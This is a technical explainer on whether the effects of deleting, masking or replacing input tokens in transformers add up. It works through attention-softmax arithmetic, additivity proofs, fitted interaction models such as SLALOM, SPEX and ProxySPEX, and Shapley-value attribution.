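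### Deleting and replacing tokens under attention

Attention is the operation that combines information from different tokens in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each token j has a score s_j and a value v_j. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k).

Attention outputs a weighted average of the values. Because the weights sum to 1, removing a token increases the weights of the others.

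Suppose three tokens have equal scores and values of 3, 3 and 0. The output is the average of the values, 2. Deleting either of the first two tokens lowers the output to 1.5, an effect of 0.5. Deleting both lowers it to 0, so the joint effect is 2 and the residual is +1. Deleting only the third token raises the output to 3, an effect of −1, although its value adds nothing to the sum being averaged.

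The tokens can instead be replaced with a substitute that has a value of 0 and the same score as the originals. Replacing one token gives (0 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1, and replacing two gives 0. The separate effects are 1 and 1, and the joint effect is 2. They add up because the softmax denominator stays the same in every setting, which makes the output a sum of one term per token.

The residual depends on the substitute's score. Let r be the substitute's exponentiated score divided by that of an original token. Replacing one token then gives an output of 3/(2 + r), and the residual is 6/(2 + r) − 2.

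| r | Output with one replaced | Each single effect | Joint effect | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2 | −1 |

Deletion is the limiting case r = 0, so a substitute that receives little attention acts much like a deletion. One that receives a lot takes weight away from the remaining tokens and reverses the sign of the residual. A mask token or a vector of zeros may not have the same score as the word it replaces. Replacing the token at which the network reads its output is even more disruptive, because the scores of all the tokens depend on it.

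Many attention heads give a large share of their weight to the first token. This pattern, called an attention sink, makes the effects of deleting words closer to additive. Adding a start token of value 0, with 27 times the weight of each of the three words, makes the output 6/30 = 0.2. Deleting one word of value 3 changes the output to 3/29, an effect of about 0.097, and deleting both words of value 3 has an effect of 0.2. The residual is about 0.007, or 3% of the joint effect, compared with 50% without the start token.

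Attention sinks are common. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that about 91% of heads had a strong sink in a model trained with a fixed start token. Removing that token at test time removed the sink and greatly reduced performance, so a study that deletes words should leave it in place. Sinks seem to arise because the attention weights must sum to 1. In a small experiment in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), a network with softmax attention developed a strong sink, while one that used ReLUs instead of softmax solved the same task about as accurately without a sink.

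### Can a transformer represent an additive model?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, turn the effect of averaging into a general proof. They consider a transformer with one layer that classifies texts into two classes, and ask whether its log-odds can equal

F = b + w_1(t_1) + w_2(t_2) + … + w_n(t_n)

for every text up to some maximum length. Here t_i is the token at position i, w_i(t_i) is its weight there and b is a constant offset, not a baseline. They exclude the trivial cases in which F is constant or depends only on the first token. Some token τ must then have a non-zero weight at some position j after the first.

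The proof compares texts that consist only of τ, repeated k times:

1. The copies are identical, so they all have the same score and the same value v.
2. Softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k.
3. The attention output is k · (1/k) · v = v, whatever k is.
4. The rest of the network receives only this output and the vector for τ itself. Neither depends on k, so F is the same for every k.
5. The additive model requires F to change by w_j(τ) between j − 1 copies and j copies. This contradicts step 4.

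Using several attention heads doesn't help, because each head's output is the same for every length. Adding layers doesn't help either. If all tokens have the same vector at the start of a layer, and that vector is the same for every length, both facts still hold at the end of the layer. The argument also applies to models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The proof assumes that the network has no positional embeddings, which are vectors added to the tokens to encode their positions. Leemann and colleagues argue that adding them wouldn't matter in practice, because the layers after attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far more texts than input–output pairs that those layers can store. This counting argument is weaker than the proof because it would apply if the outputs were unrelated and had to be stored separately,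 but the network only needs a single rule that multiplies an average by the length of the text.

The proof also assumes that the text contains no special token. BERT, a model often used for classification, places one at the start of every text, but the proof treats this start token as an ordinary token. If the start token is distinct and all tokens get equal attention, k copies of τ give the start token an attention weight of 1/(k + 1), which reveals k. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses this to build an attention layer that computes a count divided by the number of tokens so far, including the start token. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) similarly shows that a first layer can recover absolute positions from a start token when each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. Dividing the average of the token weights by the start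 token's share of attention gives their sum, so in principle later layers can approximate an additive model over a limited range of lengths.

Transformers may have difficulty with additive tasks such as counting, where each counted token adds 1. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) attributes their difficulty with counting to the normalisation in softmax. According to *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and Shrestha, 2026), a single softmax attention layer with finite parameters can't output exact counts. It can give the right count after rounding, but only if its parameter vectors grow with the maximum length. Their required size grows in proportion to that length if there is no normalisation after attention, but only as the length to the power 3/4 if there is a learned one.

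The proof relies on comparing texts of different lengths, so it doesn't apply to studies that replace tokens one for one, which keeps the length fixed. Leemann and colleagues show that a transformer can compute a weighted average of token values. If all the weights are equal, the output for a text of length n is the sum of the token values divided by n. This function is additive under replacement and satisfies every assumption of the proof.

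For deletion, the proof shows that no non-trivial additive formula fits all texts, but it does not settle whether deletion effects add up in a particular text. An ablation study of that text uses only its shortened versions, which rarely consist of a single repeated word. The example with values 3, 3 and 0 is more direct evidence that deletion effects can fail to add up within one text.

Leemann and colleagues also trained standard transformers, with positional embeddings, on artificial reviews. They gave ten words fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and drew each review's label from the log-odds given by the sum of its words' weights. They then tested the models on "perfect" repeated several times. A plain ReLU network followed the rising sum fairly well, while the transformers' outputs hardly changed with length, and adding layers didn't help. A BERT model with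 four layers gave these log-odds:

| Text | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

If the effects were additive, "perfect" in second position would have a weight of 0, since adding it after "perfect" changes nothing. The prediction for "worst perfect" would then be −2.6, but the actual output is at or near the average of the two words. The training reviews had about 15 random words each, so these tests were unlike most of the training data. The results show what these models learned, and a different training set might have produced better counting.

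### Two scores per token

Since one number per token doesn't describe a weighted average, Leemann and colleagues propose a simplified model with two, which they call SLALOM. Each token has a value v and an importance s, and the predicted log-odds are

F = Σ α_i v(t_i), where α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ exp(s(t_j)).

The value is the log-odds of the token on its own, and the importance determines how much the token counts when other tokens are present. With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst" and equal importances, the prediction for the pair is −0.05. If the importance of "perfect" were higher by log 3, its weight would be 0.75, and the prediction would be 0.75 × 2.5 − 0.25 × 2.6 = 1.225.

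If a model follows this formula exactly, a researcher can recover both scores from short texts. Running each token alone gives its value. Running two tokens τ and θ with different values together gives the weight of τ,

g = (F(τ, θ) − F(θ)) / (F(τ) − F(θ)),

and the difference in importance is s(τ) − s(θ) = log(g/(1 − g)). (The last step of the published proof has the opposite sign.) Adding the same amount to every importance changes nothing, so a convention such as a total of zero fixes the rest.

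In this model, the effect of deleting token i is

Δ_i = α_i (v_i − F) / (1 − α_i).

Deleting a token therefore raises the output if the token's value is below the current output and lowers it if the value is above, regardless of the value's sign. A mildly positive word in a very positive review has a negative effect. Leemann and colleagues also combine the two scores into one, v multiplied by exp(s), to rank tokens. They derive it from the slope α_i(v_i − F) but leave out F, which can change the ranking. In the example with values 3, 3 and 0, the last token has a combined score of zero, although deleting it changes the output most.

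Researchers tested how well SLALOM predicts joint effects by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and comparing the predicted and actual changes in the output. The version of SLALOM designed for this purpose had up to 70% less mean squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. LIME and SHAP, which also assign one number to each token, did no better than LRP.

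Part of this advantage comes from how SLALOM was fitted. The researchers fitted it to thousands of versions of the same text with up to five tokens removed, which resembles the test, while LRP needs a single pass and no fitting. But LIME and SHAP also fit their scores to altered texts, so SLALOM's second score per token probably helps too. It helps much less with ranking. When the researchers tested only which tokens to insert or delete first, SLALOM was about level with SHAP on film reviews and behind it on deletions from restaurant reviews.

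They also fitted SLALOM and a linear model to the outputs of the transformers trained on artificial reviews. The table gives mean squared errors in the log-odds. DistilBERT is a smaller variant of BERT.

| Model | Layers | Linear model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 0.263 | 0.073 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.446 | 0.188 |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 0.283 | 0.108 |
| DistilBERT | 12 | 0.508 | 0.275 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.169 |
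| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.257 | 0.203 |

SLALOM fits better throughout, but only slightly for GPT-2. The reviews also varied in length, which puts the linear model at a disadvantage because even a plain average of token values is linear in the word counts only if the length is fixed. So these errors, like the deletion test, are weak evidence of how far replacement effects are from adding up.

### Depth and residual connections

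Stacking these operations lets more features interact. Suppose one layer computes x1x2 and x3x4, and the next multiplies the results. If all four inputs are 1 and their baselines are 0, fixing any one input to its baseline lowers the output by 1. Fixing all four also lowers it by 1, although the separate effects sum to 4. Each further layer of such products doubles the number of features that can interact, so ten layers could combine 1,024.

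Depth can also cancel interactions. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z for every z. If z = x1 + x2 − 1, with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0, each ReLU has a residual of −1, and the subtraction cancels them. The number of non-affine operations in a network therefore doesn't show how far its effects are from adding up.

Hamblin and colleagues computed attributions for several image networks by multiplying each activation in a layer by the gradient of a class's logit with respect to that activation. Across ImageNet photographs, the sum of a layer's attributions correlated almost perfectly with the logit for most layers, but much less strongly for very early layers and for pixels. This fits the idea that departures from linearity accumulate between the pixels and the output.

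Gradient attributions can sum to the output even when ablation effects don't add up. For max(5, 4), multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5 and 0, which sum to the output of 5, but the single-feature ablation effects sum to only 1.

In transformers, the softmax step accounts for much of the disagreement between LRP and the effects of removing one word at a time. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) found a correlation of 0.22 between the two on a set of film-review sentences. Treating the attention weights as constants in LRP's backward pass raised the correlation to 0.52, and most of the improvement came from the middle and late layers.

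Residual connections counteract some of this. They add a layer's input to its output, so the next layer receives h + G(h) instead of G(h), where h is the input and G is what the layer computes. The added copy of h is linear and creates no interaction of its own. Take network A and add the sum of its inputs to its output:

f = x1 + x2 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

At (1, 1) with baselines of 0, the output is 3 with nothing replaced, 1 with either input replaced and 0 with both replaced. Each single effect is 2 and the joint effect is 3, so the residual is −1, as in network A. Its size is now a third of the joint effect instead of all of it, and the additive share of variance rises from 67% to about 95%.

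This benefit is limited in transformers, because a residual connection carries each token's vector forward only at that token's own position. A classifier usually takes its output from one position, so information from every other token must pass through attention at least once to affect the result. A final normalisation then rescales the sum built up by the residual connections. In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the step from this sum to the logits is linear, so the direct contributions of different components to the logits add up. Their total effects can still interact, because changing one component also changes what later layers compute.

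## How close to additive are trained networks when inputs are replaced?

When researchers replace parts of an input at random, an additive model explains from about 30% to 99% of the variance in a trained network's output. The figure depends on the task, the kind of replacement and the scale of the output.

Most of the experiments estimate the additive share of variance by fitting an additive model to the network's outputs at random on/off settings and testing its predictions on other random settings. The accuracy of these predictions, R², is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average output, and negative if they are worse. The network always gives the same output for the same setting, so if R² stays below 1 however many runs go into the fit, the remaining variance comes from interactions rather than random noise.

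### Deleting sentences from a prompt

Language models often answer questions from documents in their prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, treat each sentence of these documents as a feature and delete each with probability ½. The output f is the log-odds that the language model reproduces its original statement. They fit the additive model with Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

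In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. A fit to only 32 ablations predicted the log-odds well. Two sentences accounted for most of the variation, so the outputs formed four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or absent. The effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

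Lasso can approximately determine 98 coefficients from 32 runs if only a few sentences matter, whereas ordinary regression can't determine them from so few runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a statistical result that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. A longer text therefore requires few additional runs if k stays the same.

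Cohen-Wang and colleagues also measured how the error on held-out ablations depends on the number of runs, using 1,000 news articles to summarise and 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Lasso reached a low error with fewer runs than ordinary least squares. They attribute this to the small number of relevant sentences, but they counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. If two sentences give the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, as in network B, and the count would then miss both. They expect the additive model to fail when many sources contain the same information.

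The main evaluation used 32 to 256 ablations per text and measured how well the fits ranked new ablations by the probability of the original statement. The rank correlations were high for news summaries and for two sets of questions. But a rank correlation is weaker evidence of additivity than R², because it doesn't change if the outputs pass through a strictly increasing function. A network could add up its features and then apply a steep increasing curve to the total, and an additive model would still rank every ablation correctly.

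The rank correlations were lower when the features were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because a statement depends on many words, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. They tested single words only on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, so the harder task could also explain the lower correlations.

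These experiments delete text, which can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. The second and third sentences therefore interact, because the third's effect on a statement about Charlie depends on whether the second is present.

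### A Fourier transform for two features

An additive fit can show that interactions exist, but not which features interact. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the interactions with a Fourier transform for on/off settings, which writes the output as a sum with one term for each set of features. For two features, let σ_i be −1 if feature i is on and +1 if it is off. Every function of the four settings then has the form

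f = F_0 + F_1σ_1 + F_2σ_2 + F_12σ_1σ_2.

The product σ_1σ_2 is +1 if both features are in the same state and −1 otherwise. Each coefficient is the average, over the four settings, of the output times the sign in that coefficient's term. Network A outputs 1 only when both features are on. At that setting, σ_1 and σ_2 are both −1 and their product is +1, so F_1 and F_2 are −¼ and F_12 is ¼.

| Coefficient | Network A (AND) | Network B (OR) |
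|---|---|---|
| F_0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| F_1 and F_2 | −1/4 each | −1/4 each |
| F_12 | +1/4 | −1/4 |

F_12 is always the interaction residual divided by −4, so it is zero exactly when the pair is additive. The squares of all the coefficients except F_0 add up to the variance of the output. In both networks the variance is 3/16 and the single-feature terms contribute 2/16, so the additive share is 2/3, as calculated earlier.

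With n features there are 2ⁿ coefficients, far too many to compute one by one for a long text. SPEX assumes that only a few are large, and chooses the settings so that it can find them. Network A is enough to show the idea. Suppose a researcher runs it only with both features on or both off. Then σ_1 and σ_2 have the same value σ, and the output is

(F_0 + F_12) + (F_1 + F_2)σ.

The two outputs are 1 and 0, so F_0 + F_12 = ½ and F_1 + F_2 = −½. Each sum mixes two coefficients. To separate them, the researcher repeats the runs with feature 2 in the opposite state, which changes the signs of F_12 and F_2:

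(F_0 − F_12) + (F_1 − F_2)σ.

Both outputs are now 0, so F_0 = F_12 = ¼ and F_1 = F_2 = −¼.

For a long input, each sum mixes a huge number of coefficients, but often only one of them is large. Changing the state of some features either reverses the sign of that coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which features belong to its set. After several such changes, the pattern of reversals identifies the set. The small coefficients in the same sum act like noise, so SPEX chooses which features to change using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy channel.

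### Additive fits to masked text

Kang and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT judged whether film reviews were positive, the features were words, and f was the logit for "positive". In the other two, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions using a given text. The features were words for DROP and sentences for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For both, f was based on the log-perplexity of the model's original answer, which is equivalent to the answer's average log-probability per token.

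They replaced random features with a token that stands for an unknown word, using about 16,000 runs for the shortest inputs and 43,000 for the longest. They then tested on another 10,000 random settings per input. The table gives the average R² for selected input lengths. The additive column comes from ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients but keeps them all. The next column adds a term for every pair of features, which takes too much computation for longer inputs.

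| Task | Features in the input | Additive | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.43 | – | 0.67 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
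| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

An additive model describes network outputs fairly well for short film reviews and poorly for questions. The outputs become less additive as the reviews get longer but, if anything, more additive as the questions get longer. Length may not be the cause, because each length group contains different texts.

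For the shortest inputs, Kang and colleagues also fitted all interactions of up to three and up to four features, which shows roughly how much variance each size of interaction contributes. In film reviews of 8 to 15 words, single words explain 84% of the variance, pairs add 12 percentage points, triples add 3, and sets of four add about 1. In HotpotQA texts of 8 to 15 sentences, single sentences explain only 38%, pairs add 25 points, triples add 14, and sets of four add 7. The remaining 16% for HotpotQA comes from larger sets or from errors in the fit.

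The tasks may explain this. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns the prediction from positive to negative, but only because "fails" follows it. Many reviews contain a phrase like this, but most of their words probably express praise or criticism on their own. A HotpotQA question can require two or three facts together, which resembles an AND. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction that SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

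SPEX's near-perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive than it seems, because a review of eight words has only 256 settings and the runs used for the fit can cover all of them, including those in the test. On the longest reviews, SPEX leaves 29% of the variance unexplained, so either there are many small interactions or the search misses some large ones. For HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences, a fit that includes every pair does slightly better than SPEX.

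Kang and colleagues also tested Shapley values as an additive model. Shapley values add up to the joint effect of all the features by construction, but for most of the longer texts their predictions were worse than a constant, with an average R² of −17 for the longest reviews. So a set of scores can match the total exactly and still be useless for predicting the effect of removing half of the features.

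### Does the additive model just need more runs?

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the additive fits are not poor because of too few runs to estimate the coefficients. It varies the number of runs from 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n for an input with n features, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features. As the number increases, the accuracy of the additive Lasso fit levels off, while a fit with interactions continues to improve. If the additive model only lacked data, it would improve too.

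ProxySPEX first trains boosted decision trees to predict the network's output from the on/off settings. Each tree splits the settings by one feature after another, so it can represent interactions, and a short calculation gives its exact Fourier coefficients. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy. Averaged over the datasets tested, it was about 15% to 25% more accurate than the additive fit.

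They tested the same three text tasks as Kang and colleagues, restricted to fairly long inputs, and added image captioning with CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption matches a picture. There the features were the 48 patches of each image together with the words of its caption, and f was a measure of how well CLIP matched the pair compared with other images and captions. (For HotpotQA, the main text and the appendix name different Llama models, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment should check the code.)

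The method works because the large Fourier coefficients tend to form a hierarchy. If the coefficient for three features is among the largest, the coefficients for the pairs within that set usually are too. In 20 samples each from film reviews and image captioning, over 80% of the subsets with one feature removed also had coefficients among the largest.

This doesn't show that the network combines features in stages. The AND of three features outputs 1 only when all three are on, so no pair has any effect without the third. Yet its Fourier coefficients, including those for single features and pairs, all have size 1/8, so a single three-way interaction looks like a perfect hierarchy. The pattern is useful for finding interactions, but some of it may come from the transform rather than the network.

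### Swapping one piece of text for another

In Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, the features are not present or absent. Each prompt has several slots, and each slot always contains one of a fixed set of options. The researchers used four kinds of text:

| Text in the prompt | Slots | Options per slot |
|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 10 | 200 |
| Story in different paraphrases | 20 | 10 |
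| Story with different typos | 20 | 6 |
| Request metadata, such as a region or a timestamp | 12 | 6 |

This text preceded one of three unrelated questions, each with two possible answers: whether the model preferred 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model was conscious. The output was the log-odds of one answer against the other. The study covered 16 language models, with 12,000 random prompts for each combination of model, text and question.

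The additive model has one coefficient β_i(u) for each option u in each slot i:

predicted log-odds = β_0 + β_1(s_1) + … + β_L(s_L),

where L is the number of slots and s_i is the option in slot i. The median R² on held-out prompts was about 0.75. The middle 90% of combinations ranged from 0.54 to 0.93, and the full range was roughly 0.3 to 0.99.

No option in this design stands for "off", so a researcher who wants a single-feature effect has to choose one of the options as the baseline b. If the model were exactly additive, replacing u with b in slot i would lower the log-odds by β_i(u) − β_i(b), whatever the other slots contained. These coefficients don't predict the effect of replacing u with a mask token.

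Some of the missing accuracy may be estimation error. The animal lists require 2,000 coefficients, and each animal appears in each position only about 60 times in 12,000 prompts. The paraphrased stories require 200 coefficients, and each option appears about 1,200 times.

The fits are better than most of those for masked text, but the design favours additivity. Changing a typo or rephrasing a sentence alters the input only slightly, and in a smooth network the effects of small changes nearly add up. The prompts also remain ordinary text, apart from the typos. Most importantly, nothing in the slots helps to answer the question, so the model never has to combine two of them as it would combine two facts in HotpotQA. The result is good evidence about the influence of irrelevant text, but it doesn't show that the effects of relevant facts add up.

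### Exact descriptions with AND and OR interactions

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model's output exactly instead of approximating it with an additive model. The features are the words of a multiple-choice question and its options, and f is the log-odds of the correct answer. They mask every combination of these words but leave the rest of the prompt, such as "Answer:", unchanged.

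Each set of words S has an AND interaction, which adds I_S to the output only if all the words in S are present. These amounts follow the same inclusion–exclusion formula as the residuals, but start from the fully masked text. With two words, I_1 and I_2 are therefore the restore-one effects, and I_12 is the interaction residual with its sign reversed. For each of the 2ⁿ masked inputs, f(neither) plus the interactions whose words are all present provably equals the model's exact output.

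This match would hold for any numbers. Suppose four rolls of a die give 2 for neither word, 5 for word 1 only, 1 for word 2 only and 6 for both. Then I_1 = 5 − 2 = 3, I_2 = 1 − 2 = −1 and I_12 = 6 − 5 − 1 + 2 = 2, and the sum for both words is 2 + 3 − 1 + 2 = 6. The sum always matches because there are as many adjustable amounts as outputs, and each amount makes up whatever the smaller sets leave over. The match therefore can't be evidence about how a model works, although Qin and colleagues rely partly on this theorem when they treat the interactions as the patterns that make up the model's internal logic.

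Their sparsity result is more informative, because the construction doesn't guarantee sparsity and random numbers wouldn't show it. Most of the interactions they measured were close to zero, and the largest 3% or 5% reproduced the outputs for all masked inputs with little error.

However, 3% can be many interactions. One of their examples asks which animal does not lay eggs and has 13 words, including the four options. The method assigns an AND and an OR interaction to each of the 2¹³ subsets of these words, for a total of 16,384 interactions, so 3% is about 490 and 5% is about 820. An additive model of the same question would have 14 terms, one for each word and a constant.

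The choice of allowed terms also affects how sparse the description is. If ten sentences all state the same fact and any one is enough for the answer, a single OR interaction describes the output. Describing it with only AND interactions takes 1,023. When both kinds are allowed, there are about twice as many terms as outputs, so many descriptions fit exactly. Qin and colleagues use a method designed to find a sparse one.

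Sparsity and additivity are also different properties. Network A needs only one AND interaction, yet its single-feature effects sum to twice the joint effect. By contrast, an additive model in which every word matters needs an interaction for each word. The sparsity result means that a limited number of combinations may describe a model well, but it doesn't measure what share of the variance is additive.

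The study mainly examines how these interactions change when the wording around the question changes slightly, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". Across the models tested, when the rewording changed the model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

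The arithmetic should produce some instability. An interaction of four words is a sum of 16 outputs with alternating signs. If a new wording changes each output by an independent error of typical size e, the interaction changes by about 4e, and with eight words by about 16e. Qin and colleagues do find that interactions of many words are the most sensitive. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform over AND interactions partly because it doesn't amplify small variations in this way. Even if some instability is expected, measurements made with one prompt template may not carry over to another.

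### Comparing tasks and output scales

| Study | Change to the input | Output | Result for additive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Delete sentences | Log-odds of a statement | High rank correlation |
| Kang and colleagues, film reviews | Mask words | Logit | R² 0.59 to 0.84 |
| Kang and colleagues, questions | Mask words or sentences | Log-perplexity | R² 0.29 to 0.53 |
| Boix-Adsera and Tessler | Swap irrelevant text | Log-odds of two answers | Median R² about 0.75 |

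Effects look most additive for irrelevant text and short film reviews, and least additive for questions that combine several facts. This difference may not be entirely due to the tasks, because the studies also differ in how they change the input and measure the output, and no two rows differ in only one respect.

The scale alone could account for some of it, because a log-probability flattens out when an answer is nearly certain. In the earlier example, either replacement alone lowers the log-odds from 5 to 3 and both together lower them to 1, so the effects add up exactly. On the log-probability scale, each replacement alone lowers the value by 0.04 and both together lower it by 0.31, nearly four times the sum of the separate effects. Kang and colleagues' fits to the two sets of questions may therefore include interactions that would shrink or disappear on the log-odds scale. Their fits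 to film reviews don't have this particular problem, because they use logits, which have no upper limit.

These choices complicate comparisons between studies. On HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that additive models worked well, while Kang and colleagues found that they explained only about half of the variance or less. Both findings can be right because the studies used different designs. The first deleted sentences, used the log-odds of one statement at a time and scored only the ranking, while the second masked sentences, used the log-perplexity of the whole answer and scored the size of the errors. Testing whether the model itself combines the sentences additively would require repeating both studies with the same design.

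### Why a high R² doesn't validate the effects at one input

Even an additive fit with an R² close to 1 can be completely wrong about the effect of removing one feature from the full input. Suppose a prompt has 100 sentences that each support the same answer, and the output is the number of sentences present, up to a maximum of 70:

f = min(number of sentences present, 70).

If each sentence is kept with probability ½, about 50 remain, and more than 70 remain in only about one in 60,000 settings. In almost every setting, the output is the number of sentences present, so an additive model with a coefficient of 1 for each sentence fits almost perfectly. A test on 10,000 random settings would probably show no error.

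Deleting any one sentence from the full prompt, however, leaves 99 sentences and an output of 70, so each single-feature effect is 0. Deleting any 30 sentences together also changes nothing, although the additive model predicts a fall of 30. Deleting all 100 lowers the output by 70, while the single-feature effects sum to 0 and the model's coefficients sum to 100.

The fit is accurate for the settings it was tested on. Each coefficient is the average effect of a sentence when about half of the others are missing, whereas Δ_i is its effect when all the others are present. As the input gets longer, random settings provide less information about texts close to the original. In a 1,000-word review, nearly all random settings keep between 450 and 550 words, so a test based on them includes no text that is missing only a few words.

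A low R² doesn't rule out additive effects near the full input. A network's output on a 100-sentence input could be the sum of a small separate effect for each sentence present, plus 100 if at least 95 sentences are present. Deleting up to five sentences would then produce exactly additive changes. Only tests with small deletions would show this, and sampling random halves of the input almost never produces them.

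LIME partly addresses this by giving more weight to settings close to the full input. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, this weighting made little difference to R², but they measured R² over uniformly random settings, so the test provides little evidence about whether LIME was better near the full input.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared fitted coefficients with single-feature effects more directly. They deleted the one, three or five sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. If only one sentence is deleted, the one with the largest single-feature effect is by definition the best choice. If the effects added up on the log-odds scale, the three or five sentences with the largest effects would also be the best choice. In their tests, the coefficients from 32 random ablations matched or beat the single-feature effects. Wherever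 the coefficients did better with three or five sentences, the single-feature effects can't have been additive, even though an additive model fitted to random halves of the text had ranked the sentences well.

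## How can an effect that features produce jointly be divided among them?

When single-feature effects don't sum to the joint effect, a researcher can still divide the joint effect among the features, for example by removing them one after another and recording the change in output at each step. The steps lead from the full input to the baseline, so the changes always sum to the joint effect. But each feature's share depends on the order of removal.

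| Order of removal | Network A: shares of features 1 and 2 | Network B: shares of features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2, then 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Network A needs both inputs, so the first removal lowers the output from 1 to 0 and the second has no further effect. In network B, either input is enough, so the first removal changes nothing and the second is credited with the whole effect. Each network treats its two inputs alike, so there is no reason to prefer one order of removal over the other.

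### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for games in which several players earn a payoff together. In a network, the players are the features and the payoff is their joint effect. Each feature's Shapley value is its share averaged over all orders, which is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for every feature in the table.

Most papers start from the baseline and add features instead of removing them. This gives the same average, because reversing an order of removal produces an order of addition with the same steps.

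Ten features can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Many orders pass through the same settings, so an exact calculation for d features needs only 2^d runs of the network. That is still too many for long inputs, so researchers have to sample orders at random, with each order taking d + 1 runs.

The Shapley value φ_i can also be written in terms of the interaction residuals:

φ_i = Δ_i + Σ I_T/|T|,

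where the sum covers every set T that contains feature i and at least one other feature. Each residual is split equally among the features in its set. Network A has a residual of −1, so each feature gets 1 − ½. Network B has a residual of +1, so each gets 0 + ½. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use the same equal split for interactions measured by adding features. If all residuals are zero, the Shapley value is simply the single-feature effect.

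The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other division satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the joint effect.
- Symmetry: two features that always change the output by the same amount get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a network is the sum of two functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two functions.

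(Some papers call the last axiom "additivity", but it holds for every network, whether or not the effects add up.)

Efficiency and symmetry alone determine the result for networks A and B. The joint effect is 1 and the two inputs are interchangeable, so each must get 0.5. Any method that gives one number per feature and satisfies these two axioms will assign the same values to an AND and an OR.

### Shapley values as an additive fit

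Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, build on another description of the Shapley values, as the coefficients of an additive model. The model has to match the output exactly at the full input and at the baseline. Elsewhere it minimises the squared error, with a weight for each setting proportional to

1 / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where s is the number of features that are on and C(d, s) is the number of settings with s features on. All the settings with s features on therefore have a combined weight proportional to 1/(s(d − s)). With 100 features, the settings with only one feature on together count about 25 times as much as the settings with 50 on. If each feature is instead on with probability ½, about 8% of the sampled settings have exactly 50 features on, and practically none have just one.

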